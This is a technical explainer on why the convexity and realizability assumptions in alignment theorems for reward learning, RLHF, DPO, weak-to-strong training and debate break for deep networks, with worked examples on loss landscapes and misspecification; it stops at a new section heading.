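# How convexity and realizability assumptions in alignment theorems break for deep networks

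## What alignment theorems promise, and on what conditions

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most work on it is experimental, but a smaller part is mathematical. Researchers describe a training method in a simplified setting and prove that it yields something desirable under stated conditions. Some theorems cover when people's choices between pairs of answers reveal what they value, and others cover when a strong model will outperform the weaker model that supplied its training labels.

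Alignment theorems often assume *realizability* and *convexity*. Realizability means that the true function, which training should recover, is among the functions the learner can output. Convexity has several senses, all involving averages. Roughly, the average of two permitted solutions is itself permitted, or is no worse than the two are on average. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition exactly.

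### Basic terms

The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions a learner can output. An engineer fixes a neural network's architecture (how many layers, how wide, how they connect), and training then adjusts the *weights*, the numbers inside the network. A large language model has billions of weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and the hypothesis class is the set of all these functions.

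A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a function's output is on one example. For numerical outputs, it is usually the squared difference from the correct value. Training reduces the training loss, which is the average over the training examples. The goal is a low expected loss, which is the average over all the examples that could turn up. The *population minimizer* is the function in the hypothesis class with the lowest expected loss, which training would find with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Nobody can compute it for a real network and a real task, but many theorems are about it.

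*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons a trained network can fall short of the best possible predictor. Approximation error is the gap between the population minimizer within the network class and the best predictor of any kind. Statistical error comes from using a finite sample instead of the whole population. Optimization error is the gap between the training loss the algorithm reached and the lowest training loss in the class. On average, the excess expected loss is at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. Many analyses set the optimization error to zero by studying an exact minimizer of the training loss, and they don't address how to find it.

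### A line and a curve

Suppose someone fits a straight line, y = ax + b, by least squares to data that come from the line y = 2x + 1 with some random noise. The hypothesis class is the set of all straight lines, and the weights are a and b. The true line is in the class, so the problem is realizable, and with enough data the fitted weights get close to a = 2 and b = 1.

The class is also convex. For example, averaging y = 2x + 1 and y = −2x + 3 at every x gives y = 2, another straight line. The loss is convex in the weights too. Plotted over a and b, it forms a bowl with no side valleys where a procedure that only moves downhill could get stuck.

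Suppose the data now come from the curve y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. No straight line matches this curve. The population minimizer is y = x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, which more data will not lower. The problem is now *misspecified*, a term that also covers wrong assumptions about where the data come from. The class is still the set of straight lines and the loss is still convex, so least squares finds the minimizer as reliably as before, but the minimizer is no longer the correct function.

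Convexity and realizability can each fail while the other holds. Large networks often come close to satisfying realizability but not convexity. The functions they can represent include one near the truth, but their loss is not convex in the weights, and averaging the outputs of two networks can give a function that no network of the same architecture computes.

### The methods that the theorems describe

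**Reward learning.** A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome, higher for better. Writing one that encourages the right behaviour is hard for complicated tasks, so researchers try to infer one from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the classic version, the data are a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action. The inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's actions follow from their reward. In typical models, the person acts optimally, or optimally with noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic behavioural model will ever be free of misspecification, because a complete one would require answers to many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

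**The Bradley–Terry model.** For language models the usual data are comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, is an assumption about how those picks depend on reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. The probability of winning depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

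**Two-stage RLHF.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its two-stage form, begins by fitting a reward model to human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry assumption. The second stage trains the language model, which is itself a policy over responses, to maximize

(expected reward) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. It penalizes drift from the reference policy, and the weight β sets how strongly. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) name realizability of the true reward as the key assumption behind the two stages.

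Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. If the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, the exact solution to the objective above would give each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Solving this formula for r gives an implied reward for any policy, and DPO fits that implied reward to the comparisons. The realizability assumption therefore shifts from the reward model to the policy class, which must contain the optimal policy.

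In **weak-to-strong training**, a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, though less accurate than when it was trained on ground-truth labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the strong model's gain over the weak one to the *misfit*, the strong model's error measured against the weak model's labels.

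*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to argue against each other. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that both agents tell the truth at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

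### Four kinds of guarantee

Readers can easily take a theorem about one of these methods to prove more than it does, because "the method works" could mean that the desired solution exists, that the data determine it, that a finite amount of data is enough to estimate it, or that the training procedure finds it. No claim in this list automatically implies the next.

The best-known theorem about debate is an existence theorem. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, there is a fast judging procedure under which optimal play gives the right answer. Realizability holds automatically in their setting because the debaters have unlimited computing power and can play whatever strategy is best. For networks of limited size, theorists have to assume that the best strategy is one the network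 can play. Restricting the players' strategies also makes convexity relevant, because the standard proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on the strategy sets being convex.

Proving that a winning strategy exists does not show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues, against much of the earlier theory, that debaters may have no way of finding a winning strategy even if one exists exactly when the proposed answer is correct. The 2018 paper itself lists reaching an approximate equilibrium by gradient descent as a separate hope.

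**Identification.** Even unlimited data often would not single out the solution. Skalse and Abate point out that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, so no amount of watching that policy will tell them apart. Comparisons do better if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Under that model, a response that wins with probability p must lead by log(p/(1 − p)) in reward, so known probabilities fix the reward differences between the responses that people compared. Identification depends mainly on realizability, in the broad sense that the assumed account of human choice is correct, and little on convexity.

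**Estimation.** An estimation guarantee for finite data has the form "with n examples, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ". In the simplest textbook case, the hypothesis class H is finite and contains the true function, a condition called realizability. Then log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. For a million functions, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, that is about 1,850 examples. Without realizability, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best function in its class, which may still have a large error.

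Recent alignment results extend this programme to rewards. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that a class of reward functions is learnable, under its definition of learnability, exactly when the class's "alignment dimension" is finite. Loosely, this dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of which response is right and which is wrong. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends the textbook framework from a single loss to a family of proxies for what people want, and analyses how many of them a learner must see to do well on the rest. The answer depends on how well the family represents the intended objective and on assumptions connecting the proxies seen in training to the unseen ones, so more examples of a badly chosen proxy would not make up for a poor family or a failed assumption.

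The last kind of guarantee concerns the training algorithm, and it is where convexity in the weights matters most. If the loss is convex in the weights, gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the lowest loss from any starting point, whether or not the model class contains the truth. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the alignment work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Pfau notes that efficient convergence has been proven for convex losses, but that the models now in use usually don't have convex losses. Jiao and colleagues explain that when a general network reaches a point where the loss has stopped falling, this does not limit how far that loss is from the lowest one. Training guarantees also exist for some non-convex cases, such as very wide networks that stay close to a linear approximation of themselves, but they have their own conditions.

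Many theorems define the trained model as the optimum of its training objective, so they do not address whether training would reach it. In the main result of Charikar and colleagues, the strong model is defined as the function in its class with the least expected squared error against the weak teacher's labels. That error is called the misfit. If the class is convex and contains the true function, the strong model's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the misfit. This bound therefore assumes realizability, a convex class, and perfect optimization with unlimited data.

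The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) will meet a specification. It treats evidence that training actually converges as a separate requirement. The team says the field is currently far from being able to base a safety argument on such guarantees.

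### When an assumption fails

A theorem has the form "if A, then B". When A is false, B may be true or false. A network that violates the assumptions of a theorem about reward learning therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem can't be cited as support for that network either. For example, the theorem that least squares recovers the true line does not apply to data from y = x², yet the fitted line is typically off by only about 0.07 on outputs that run from 0 to 1. That is accurate enough for some purposes, but one has to look at the errors to know.

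Mathematicians can sometimes weaken a theorem's assumptions by accepting a weaker conclusion. Charikar and colleagues do this by assuming only *approximate realizability*, where some function in the class lies within a small distance ε of the truth, though they still require the class to be convex. Their bound then gains an extra term of order √ε, plus terms for finite data that vanish as the sample grows. The √ε term can be much larger than ε itself, since an ε of 0.01 becomes 0.1 before any constants.

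Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward class contains the true reward, the policy class lacks the optimal policy, and DPO ends up strictly worse than two-stage RLHF even with infinite data. The theorem that the two methods agree therefore does not hold in general without its realizability assumption. The counterexample does not show how often real training runs resemble the constructed case, but there is reason to worry that some do. The same researchers point to a well-known system with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion, a large mismatch in what the two can represent.

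Experiments can therefore test whether a theorem is useful for networks that break its assumptions. Shi and colleagues froze the first half of the layers in a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to restrict the policy class. With an accurate reward model, two-stage RLHF then beat DPO, as their analysis predicts. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is modest because the model is tiny by current standards and the experimenters imposed the restriction themselves.

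## Three meanings of convexity, and which of them a deep network has

Convexity can describe a set of functions, how a loss depends on a network's outputs, or how the loss depends on the network's weights. Fitting a straight line by least squares involves all three kinds, which makes them easy to confuse. With a deep network, the loss is generally convex in the outputs but not in the weights, and the set of functions the network can represent is not convex either.

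For any number t between 0 and 1:

- A **set of functions** is convex if, whenever it contains f and g, it also contains their weighted average t·f + (1 − t)·g.
- A loss ℓ(u, y), for output u and correct answer y, is convex **in the outputs** if ℓ(t·u + (1 − t)·v, y) ≤ t·ℓ(u, y) + (1 − t)·ℓ(v, y).
- A training loss L(w) is convex **in the weights** if L(t·w + (1 − t)·w′) ≤ t·L(w) + (1 − t)·L(w′).

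When the model is a straight line, its outputs depend linearly on its weights. Averaging two weight settings therefore averages the two lines, and a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the weights. In a network with a hidden layer, weights from different layers multiply one another and a nonlinear function is applied between the layers. Averaging two weight settings then generally doesn't average the outputs, so a loss that is convex in the outputs may not be convex in the weights.

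The usual losses are convex in the network's outputs. For squared error, the average loss of two outputs u and v exceeds the loss of their midpoint by (u − v)²/4. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is log(Σₖ e^(zₖ)) minus the score of the correct word, where zₖ is the network's score for word k. It is convex because the first term is convex and the second is linear. The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−d)) for a reward difference d, is also convex in d. Averaging the outputs of two reward models therefore never gives a loss above the average of their two losses, whatever their architecture. However, a single network of the same size may not be able to represent the averaged function.

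### The functions of a fixed architecture

Most modern theory uses the ReLU unit, which computes ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The class of networks with one such unit, a·ReLU(wx + b) + c, is not convex. It contains ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) but not their average, |x|/2, because |x|/2 slopes on both sides of its kink and a single unit is flat on one side. Two units can compute |x|/2. More generally, the average of two one-hidden-layer networks of width N is a one-hidden-layer network of width 2N, so convexity fails because the class fixes the width.

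*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that a fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer can give a convex set of functions only if its activation function is a polynomial. None of the common activation functions is a polynomial, and all of them satisfy the mild smoothness condition the proof assumes. The proof counts the set's centres. A centre is a function whose line segments to all other members stay inside the set, so in a convex set every member is a centre. The set can have no more linearly independent centres than the network has weights. But shifting a network's function sideways gives another function of the same network, and without a polynomial activation these shifts include infinitely many linearly independent functions, so they cannot all be centres.

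Near-convexity also fails for ReLU and sigmoid networks, at least if it means that every average of functions in the class lies within some fixed distance ε of the class. Scaling the functions up scales up the distance, so if the average of f and g is 0.01 away from the class, the average of 1000f and 1000g is 10 away. This argument needs functions with arbitrarily large outputs. It doesn't rule out that a large network comes close to every average of functions with outputs between 0 and 1, the case that matters for most applications.

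The problem non-convexity causes is easiest to see in *projection*, which means finding the member of a set closest to a target. Under squared error, a closed convex set always has exactly one closest member, but a non-convex set can have several. For example, a single ReLU unit has no unique best fit to |x|/2 for x between −1 and 1. The function 0.2 + 0.2·ReLU(x) has a mean squared error of 1/60, against 1/48 for the best constant. Constants are the only mirror-symmetric functions in the class, so any best fit is asymmetric and its mirror image fits equally well. The average of 0.2 + 0.2·ReLU(x) and its mirror image has a lower error than either, 1/75, but it lies outside the class. Charikar and colleagues' weak-to-strong bound needs a convex class because it relies on such a projection. Petersen and colleagues add that Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which could otherwise show that a training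 procedure has a resting point, also requires a convex set.

The same set is generally not *closed*: a sequence of its members can converge to something outside it. A network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(nx) − ReLU(nx − 1), which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1/n and stays there. As n grows, this approaches a step from 0 to 1, with a mean squared error of 1/(6n) for x between −1 and 1. ReLU networks are continuous, so none of them computes the step. If the true function is a step, no network of this size is best, because another with larger weights can always get closer to it.

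Petersen and colleagues prove that the set is not closed under mean squared error for any activation function in practical use. When distance is measured by the largest error at any input, ReLU networks with one hidden layer do form a closed set, and Petersen and colleagues conjectured the same for deeper ones. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) disproves the conjecture with networks whose two hidden layers have 4 and 6 units. Assuming that the true function is continuous does not solve the problem. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026) constructs a continuous function on a square for which a ReLU network with hidden layers of 2 units and 1 unit has no best fit in mean squared error.

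For such targets the population minimizer does not exist. Petersen and colleagues show that capping the size of the weights makes the set closed again. A theorist can also often restate a result for any function whose loss is within a small amount of the lowest possible value, but neither step makes the set convex.

### Two perfect networks with a bad midpoint

The loss can be non-convex in the weights even for a network with two hidden units, f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x). The setting (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1) gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two hidden units gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) and leaves the function unchanged. The midpoint of the two settings is (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives the zero function. If the correct answer is y = x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is 0 at both settings and 1/3 at the midpoint. If the loss were convex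 in the weights, it would also be 0 at the midpoint. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead of their weights would keep the error at 0, since both networks compute the same function.

A layer of m units has m! orderings, so wide networks have very many such equivalent settings. The midpoint here is also a *stationary point*, meaning that the gradient is zero there, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. A stationary point is *spurious* if its loss is above the lowest achievable loss. It may be a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss, or a saddle point, where some small step lowers it. The zero setting is a saddle point because raising w₁ and a₁ together slightly lowers the loss.

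The loss of an *over-parameterized* network, which has more weights than training examples, is usually not convex even close to a solution. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows this, and also shows that the loss usually is convex near a solution when a network has fewer weights than examples. The smallest example of the over-parameterized case is a model with two weights, a and w, that outputs their product when the correct output is 1. Its solutions are the points on the curve aw = 1. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between any two solutions would also be a solution, but the midpoint of (2, ½) and (½, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), which gives an output of about 1.56. The error shrinks as the two solutions get closer together on the curve but never reaches zero, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood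 of a solution.

Yet engineers routinely train such networks to very low loss with plain gradient methods. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that convexity, even local convexity, cannot be the basis for analysing over-parameterized models. Theorists have responded either by changing the problem to make it convex or by finding a weaker property under which training still works.

### Restricting the network until it is convex

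The simplest way to restore convexity is to train only the final linear layer and freeze the rest. All three kinds of convexity then hold if the loss is convex in the outputs. If the frozen units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for example, the class consists of all functions a₁·ReLU(x) + a₂·ReLU(−x), including x and |x|/2, and training can no longer swap the units. But realizability can fail, because functions in this class can only have a kink at 0. A true function such as ReLU(x − ½), which has its kink at ½, lies outside the class.

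In the **linearized regime**, all the weights train but stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the network behaves like its first-order approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in w, though not in x, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the weights. The *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀), then governs training. It measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the output on x.

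The two-weight product shows when the linear approximation is good. Suppose we subtract the product's starting value, so that the output begins at 0, and the correct output is 1. From a = w = 10, the approximation predicts that raising each weight by 0.05 will give an output of 1, and the true output is 1.0025. From a = w = 0.1, it predicts that raising each weight by 5 will give an output of 1, but the true output is 26. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a general criterion for squared error. The initial error times the size of the model's second derivative, divided by the square of the size of its first derivative, should be far below 1. This ratio is 0.005 in the first case and 50 in the second.

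Scale therefore matters more than width. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant produces this regime if the output starts near zero. A two-layer network of width m also enters it as m grows if the sum over its units is divided by √m, but not if it is divided by m. The guarantees also depend on the number of weights. Chizat and colleagues prove that training converges exponentially fast to the global minimum if changing the weights can move the outputs on the training examples in every direction. Otherwise, they prove convergence only to a local minimum, and a better solution may exist farther away.

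Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks became less accurate when pushed into the linearized regime, so they doubt that this regime explains deep learning's successes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that fully nonlinear networks provably need fewer examples for some targets, because they learn useful features of the input. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens close to the linearized regime. This is encouraging for alignment, since most alignment methods are forms of fine-tuning, but it depends on the weights staying near their starting values, which has to be measured.

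**Convex reformulations** turn a network's training problem into a convex one without changing the network. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. On a finite training set, each hidden unit is on for some examples and off for the rest, and for a given on/off pattern it is linear. Pilanci and Ergen list every possible pattern and fit separate linear functions for each, with a penalty that favours using few of them. The resulting problem is convex and has the same lowest loss as the original. Each linear function belongs to a particular pattern, so no interchangeable units remain.

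The result requires weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and enough hidden units, though n + 1 always suffice for n examples. Computation is the harder limit, because the bound on the running time includes a factor (n/r)^(3r), where r is the number of dimensions the inputs span. With 1,000 examples and r = 10, that factor is 10⁶⁰. Sampling only some of the patterns worked well in the paper's experiments but makes the method inexact. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) extends the approach to a particular architecture with two ReLU layers. Neither theorem implies that ordinary gradient descent on the original weights finds the global minimum.

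### Properties weaker than convexity

The **Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition** requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, there is a number μ > 0 such that, for every w in some region,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ·L(w).

(The more general version replaces L(w) with L(w) minus the lowest loss.) The condition rules out spurious stationary points in the region, since any point with zero gradient must have zero loss. It also makes training fast. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least μL, so after time t the loss is at most e^(−μt) times its starting value.

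None of this needs convexity. For the two-weight product with loss L = ½(aw − 1)², ‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + w²)·L. The condition therefore holds with μ = 2 wherever a² + w² is at least 1, which includes the entire curve of solutions. It fails at a = w = 0, a spurious stationary point like the one in the swapping example.

For squared error, μ depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on the training examples. Liu and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide network this eigenvalue is positive at a random initialization and barely changes nearby, so training converges. If the network has fewer weights than examples, the eigenvalue is always zero and this version of the condition fails. The condition also implies that the network can reach zero training loss, which is impossible if two raters disagree about the same pair of responses. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly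 Interacting Data* (2025) proves convergence with far fewer neurons, on the order of log n for n examples, but its inputs need about n² dimensions so that they are nearly uncorrelated.

Loosely, a problem has **hidden convexity** if it is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights. The second stage of RLHF has this structure because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex in them. A theorem needs further conditions. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) writes the loss as H(c(w)), where c maps weights to outputs and H is convex. It requires that the reachable outputs form a convex set, that c is invertible, and that ‖c(w) − c(w′)‖ ≥ μ_c·‖w − w′‖ for some μ_c > 0, so the distance between two outputs is at least a fixed multiple of the distance between their weights.

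One of their examples is minimizing −w² for w between δ and 1. With c(w) = w², the problem becomes minimizing −u, which is linear, and gradient descent reaches w = 1. If δ = 0, c is still invertible, but μ_c is 0 and gradient descent started at w = 0 stays there. Even with a positive μ_c, descent can be slow. They cite a hidden-convex function with a single minimum on which, from one starting point, any descent method needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to cut the value by 75%.

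Ordinary networks don't meet the strict definition. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs, so c is not invertible. The reachable functions also don't form a convex set. Only a local argument remains. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025), which studies pairs of competing networks, explains that hidden convexity yields a PL condition only as long as the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights stays well away from losing rank. A good random initialization does not guarantee that this holds throughout training.

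### When extra neurons do not help

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) describes the landmark result that if a one-hidden-layer network is wide enough and its starting weights densely cover the possible values, gradient flow can converge only to a global minimum. But Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that a ReLU network of any width can still get stuck short of a global minimum when trained on three data points.

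The data points form a shallow V, for example (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1). Two ReLU units with biases can fit these exactly, but if the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to a network whose outputs on the three points match the least-squares line. Here the line is flat at 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.18. How small the starting weights must be depends on the data but not on the width, so adding neurons doesn't help.

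The failure begins before the loss has changed much. While the weights are tiny, the units with positive output weights rotate towards a single direction, except those that are inactive on all three points, which never move. The aligned units then grow together and act as one unit that is active on every point, which makes the network linear on the data. Fitting the V requires units with positive output weights that are active on only some of the points, and none are left after the alignment. Units with negative output weights remain, but near this solution, adding one in any direction raises the loss. The PL condition also fails, because when every active unit is active on all three points, the tangent kernel has rank at most 2, however many weights there are, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero.

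This does not contradict the positive result, which needs the units to keep covering all directions during training. Earlier proofs guaranteed this coverage with a smooth activation function or an infinite data set, and Boursier and Flammarion's setting has neither. Their theorem also requires each unit's output weight to start at least as large as its input weights. Without that condition, the network does fit these three points. Large starting weights also prevent the failure, but they lead to the linearized regime and its weaker features. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that similar failures are common when examples greatly outnumber input dimensions, and that the resulting simple functions may still predict well on new data.

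Spurious local minima can exist even when the problem is realizable. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) studies labels generated by a "teacher" ReLU network with three units. It proves, with a check in the proof language Lean, that a "student" network of any width of at least three has a spurious local minimum. The proof doesn't show how often training ends in one. In related teacher–student experiments, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports that gradient flow often got trapped when the student had as many units as the teacher. With one extra unit, nearly all of 1,000 random starts reached zero loss.

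## What happens when the truth is outside the model class

In those teacher–student experiments, the student network could represent its teacher exactly. Nobody can be sure that a network trained on human judgements can represent the function behind them exactly. But a class that lacks the true function may still contain one within a small distance ε of it, so a problem can be both misspecified and approximately realizable. The size of ε depends on how distance is measured and on the inputs. For y = x² with x between 0 and 1, the best straight line has a root-mean-square error of about 0.07, but every line is off by at least 0.125 somewhere. With x between 0 and 10, the smallest root-mean-square error rises to about 7.5.

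The definition is similar when the class consists of probability distributions. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified only if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the distribution that produced the data.

### Three failures with different remedies

A trained network can learn the wrong function because its model class doesn't contain the right one, as the class of straight lines doesn't contain y = x². A larger class can fix this.

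The truth can also lie outside the model class because the assumed model of the human is wrong, an error that a larger network would not correct. Suppose a person picks at random a fifth of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. A response that leads by 3 in reward then wins 86% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and fitting Bradley–Terry to that pair gives a lead of only 1.8.

Training can also fail to reach the right function when that function is in the class. Different starting weights can fix this, as they did for Boursier and Flammarion's V-shaped data.

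Some methods drop one of these assumptions but keep another. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with an unknown link between reward differences and choices, but still assumes for the main results that the policy class contains the optimal policy.

### Where a misspecified fit ends up

*Maximum likelihood* chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Training a language model with cross-entropy is maximum likelihood, and so is training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. When no parameter setting is correct, the method converges to the member of the model class nearest to the truth in KL divergence. White (1982) showed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber.

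Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives this in a few lines. Let p be the true distribution and q_θ the model's distribution with parameters θ. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

E[log q_θ(X)] = E[log p(X)] − KL(p ‖ q_θ),

where both expectations are over data from p. The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the KL divergence. The theorem also requires a unique nearest member and some smoothness conditions.

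If the model assumes normal noise of fixed variance, the KL divergence between two predictions is proportional to the squared difference of their means, so the nearest line to y = x² is the least-squares line. For x spread evenly between 0 and 1, that line is y = x − 1/6. For x spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. The slope triples even though the curve and the model class are the same. The line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4.

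With a correct model, the sampled inputs would not affect the limit in this way. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes defining misspecification as this dependence on the inputs. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a wrong model can look right if the inputs cover a narrow range. For example, for x between 0 and 0.1, the best line misses y = x² by less than 0.001 on average.

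This matters in alignment because the inputs often change after training. A reward model learns from one set of responses and then scores responses from a policy that has moved away from them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of correctly specified problems, plain maximum likelihood is the best method up to a constant factor when the inputs shift. Under misspecification, one can instead weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the new data than in the training data. This weighting works only if the training data cover the new inputs, so it cannot use data between 0 and 1 to fit a good line between 1 and 2.

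Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO performs the same kind of projection, with weights that depend on how often each pair of responses was compared.

Misspecification can also make the stated uncertainty wrong. Suppose someone estimates an average from a large sample, assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. The estimate still converges to the true average, but a nominal 95% interval contains it only about 49% of the time.

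### Why convexity matters more when realizability fails

Let g be the population minimizer under squared error, f any other function in the class, and Y the observed label. Expanding the squares gives

E(f − Y)² − E(g − Y)² = E(f − g)² + 2·E[(f − g)(g − Y)].

The left side is the extra loss from using f instead of g. If the problem is realizable and the noise averages to zero at every input, the last term is zero. If the class is convex, the last term is at least zero, because a small step from g towards f stays in the class and cannot lower the loss. So either assumption guarantees that a function with nearly the lowest loss is also close to g. Charikar and colleagues' weak-to-strong bound relies on the convex version of this inequality.

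When neither assumption holds, the last term can be negative and cancel the first. For example, the best fits of a single ReLU unit to |x|/2 come in mirror-image pairs with equal loss, so the left side is zero even though the two functions differ.

The inequality affects how much data a learner needs. When it holds, a function whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum typically differs from g by at most about √ε. The difference between their average losses on n examples then has a random error of about √(ε/n), which drops below ε after roughly 1/ε examples. When the inequality fails, the function may be far from g, in which case the random error is about 1/√n and the learner needs roughly 1/ε² examples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the learner needs 100 examples when the inequality holds and 10,000 when it fails.

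In *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) proved two results about *agnostic* learning, where the truth may lie outside the class. The learner must come within ε of the lowest expected loss in the class with probability 1 − δ. If the class is convex and has finite pseudodimension (a measure of its richness), on the order of (1/ε)(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. If the closure of the class is not convex, a learner that may output only members of the class needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples.

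In *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (2002), Mendelson and Williamson pointed out an error in the proof of the lower bound. Lee and colleagues published *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* in 2008. The corrected bound covers finite-dimensional classes, and also classes whose possible outputs on some finite set of inputs have a non-convex closure. Sums of a fixed number of threshold units, which are simple neural networks, meet the second condition, as does a single ReLU unit with bounded weights. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the ReLU unit can output (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), but it cannot come close to their average, (½, 0, ½), because its output either never falls or never rises as the input increases.

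Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, explains why some targets are hard. He starts with a target that has two best approximations in the class, such as |x|/2 for a single ReLU unit, and moves it slightly towards one of them, by an amount of order 1/√k for k examples. That approximation is now the better of the two, but by so little that the other often fits the k examples better, and choosing the wrong one adds error of order 1/√k. If the target stays fixed while k grows, there are eventually enough examples to tell the two apart, and the error then falls faster than 1/√k provided the class is small enough.

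The slow rate therefore limits guarantees that must hold for every target, but a particular target may be learned faster. Mendelson and Williamson prove that fast rates hold for "most" targets even in non-convex classes. A learner can also avoid the lower bound by outputting averages of models in the class, and Lee and colleagues show that this requires little extra data.

### A Bayesian learner that grows confident in bad hypotheses

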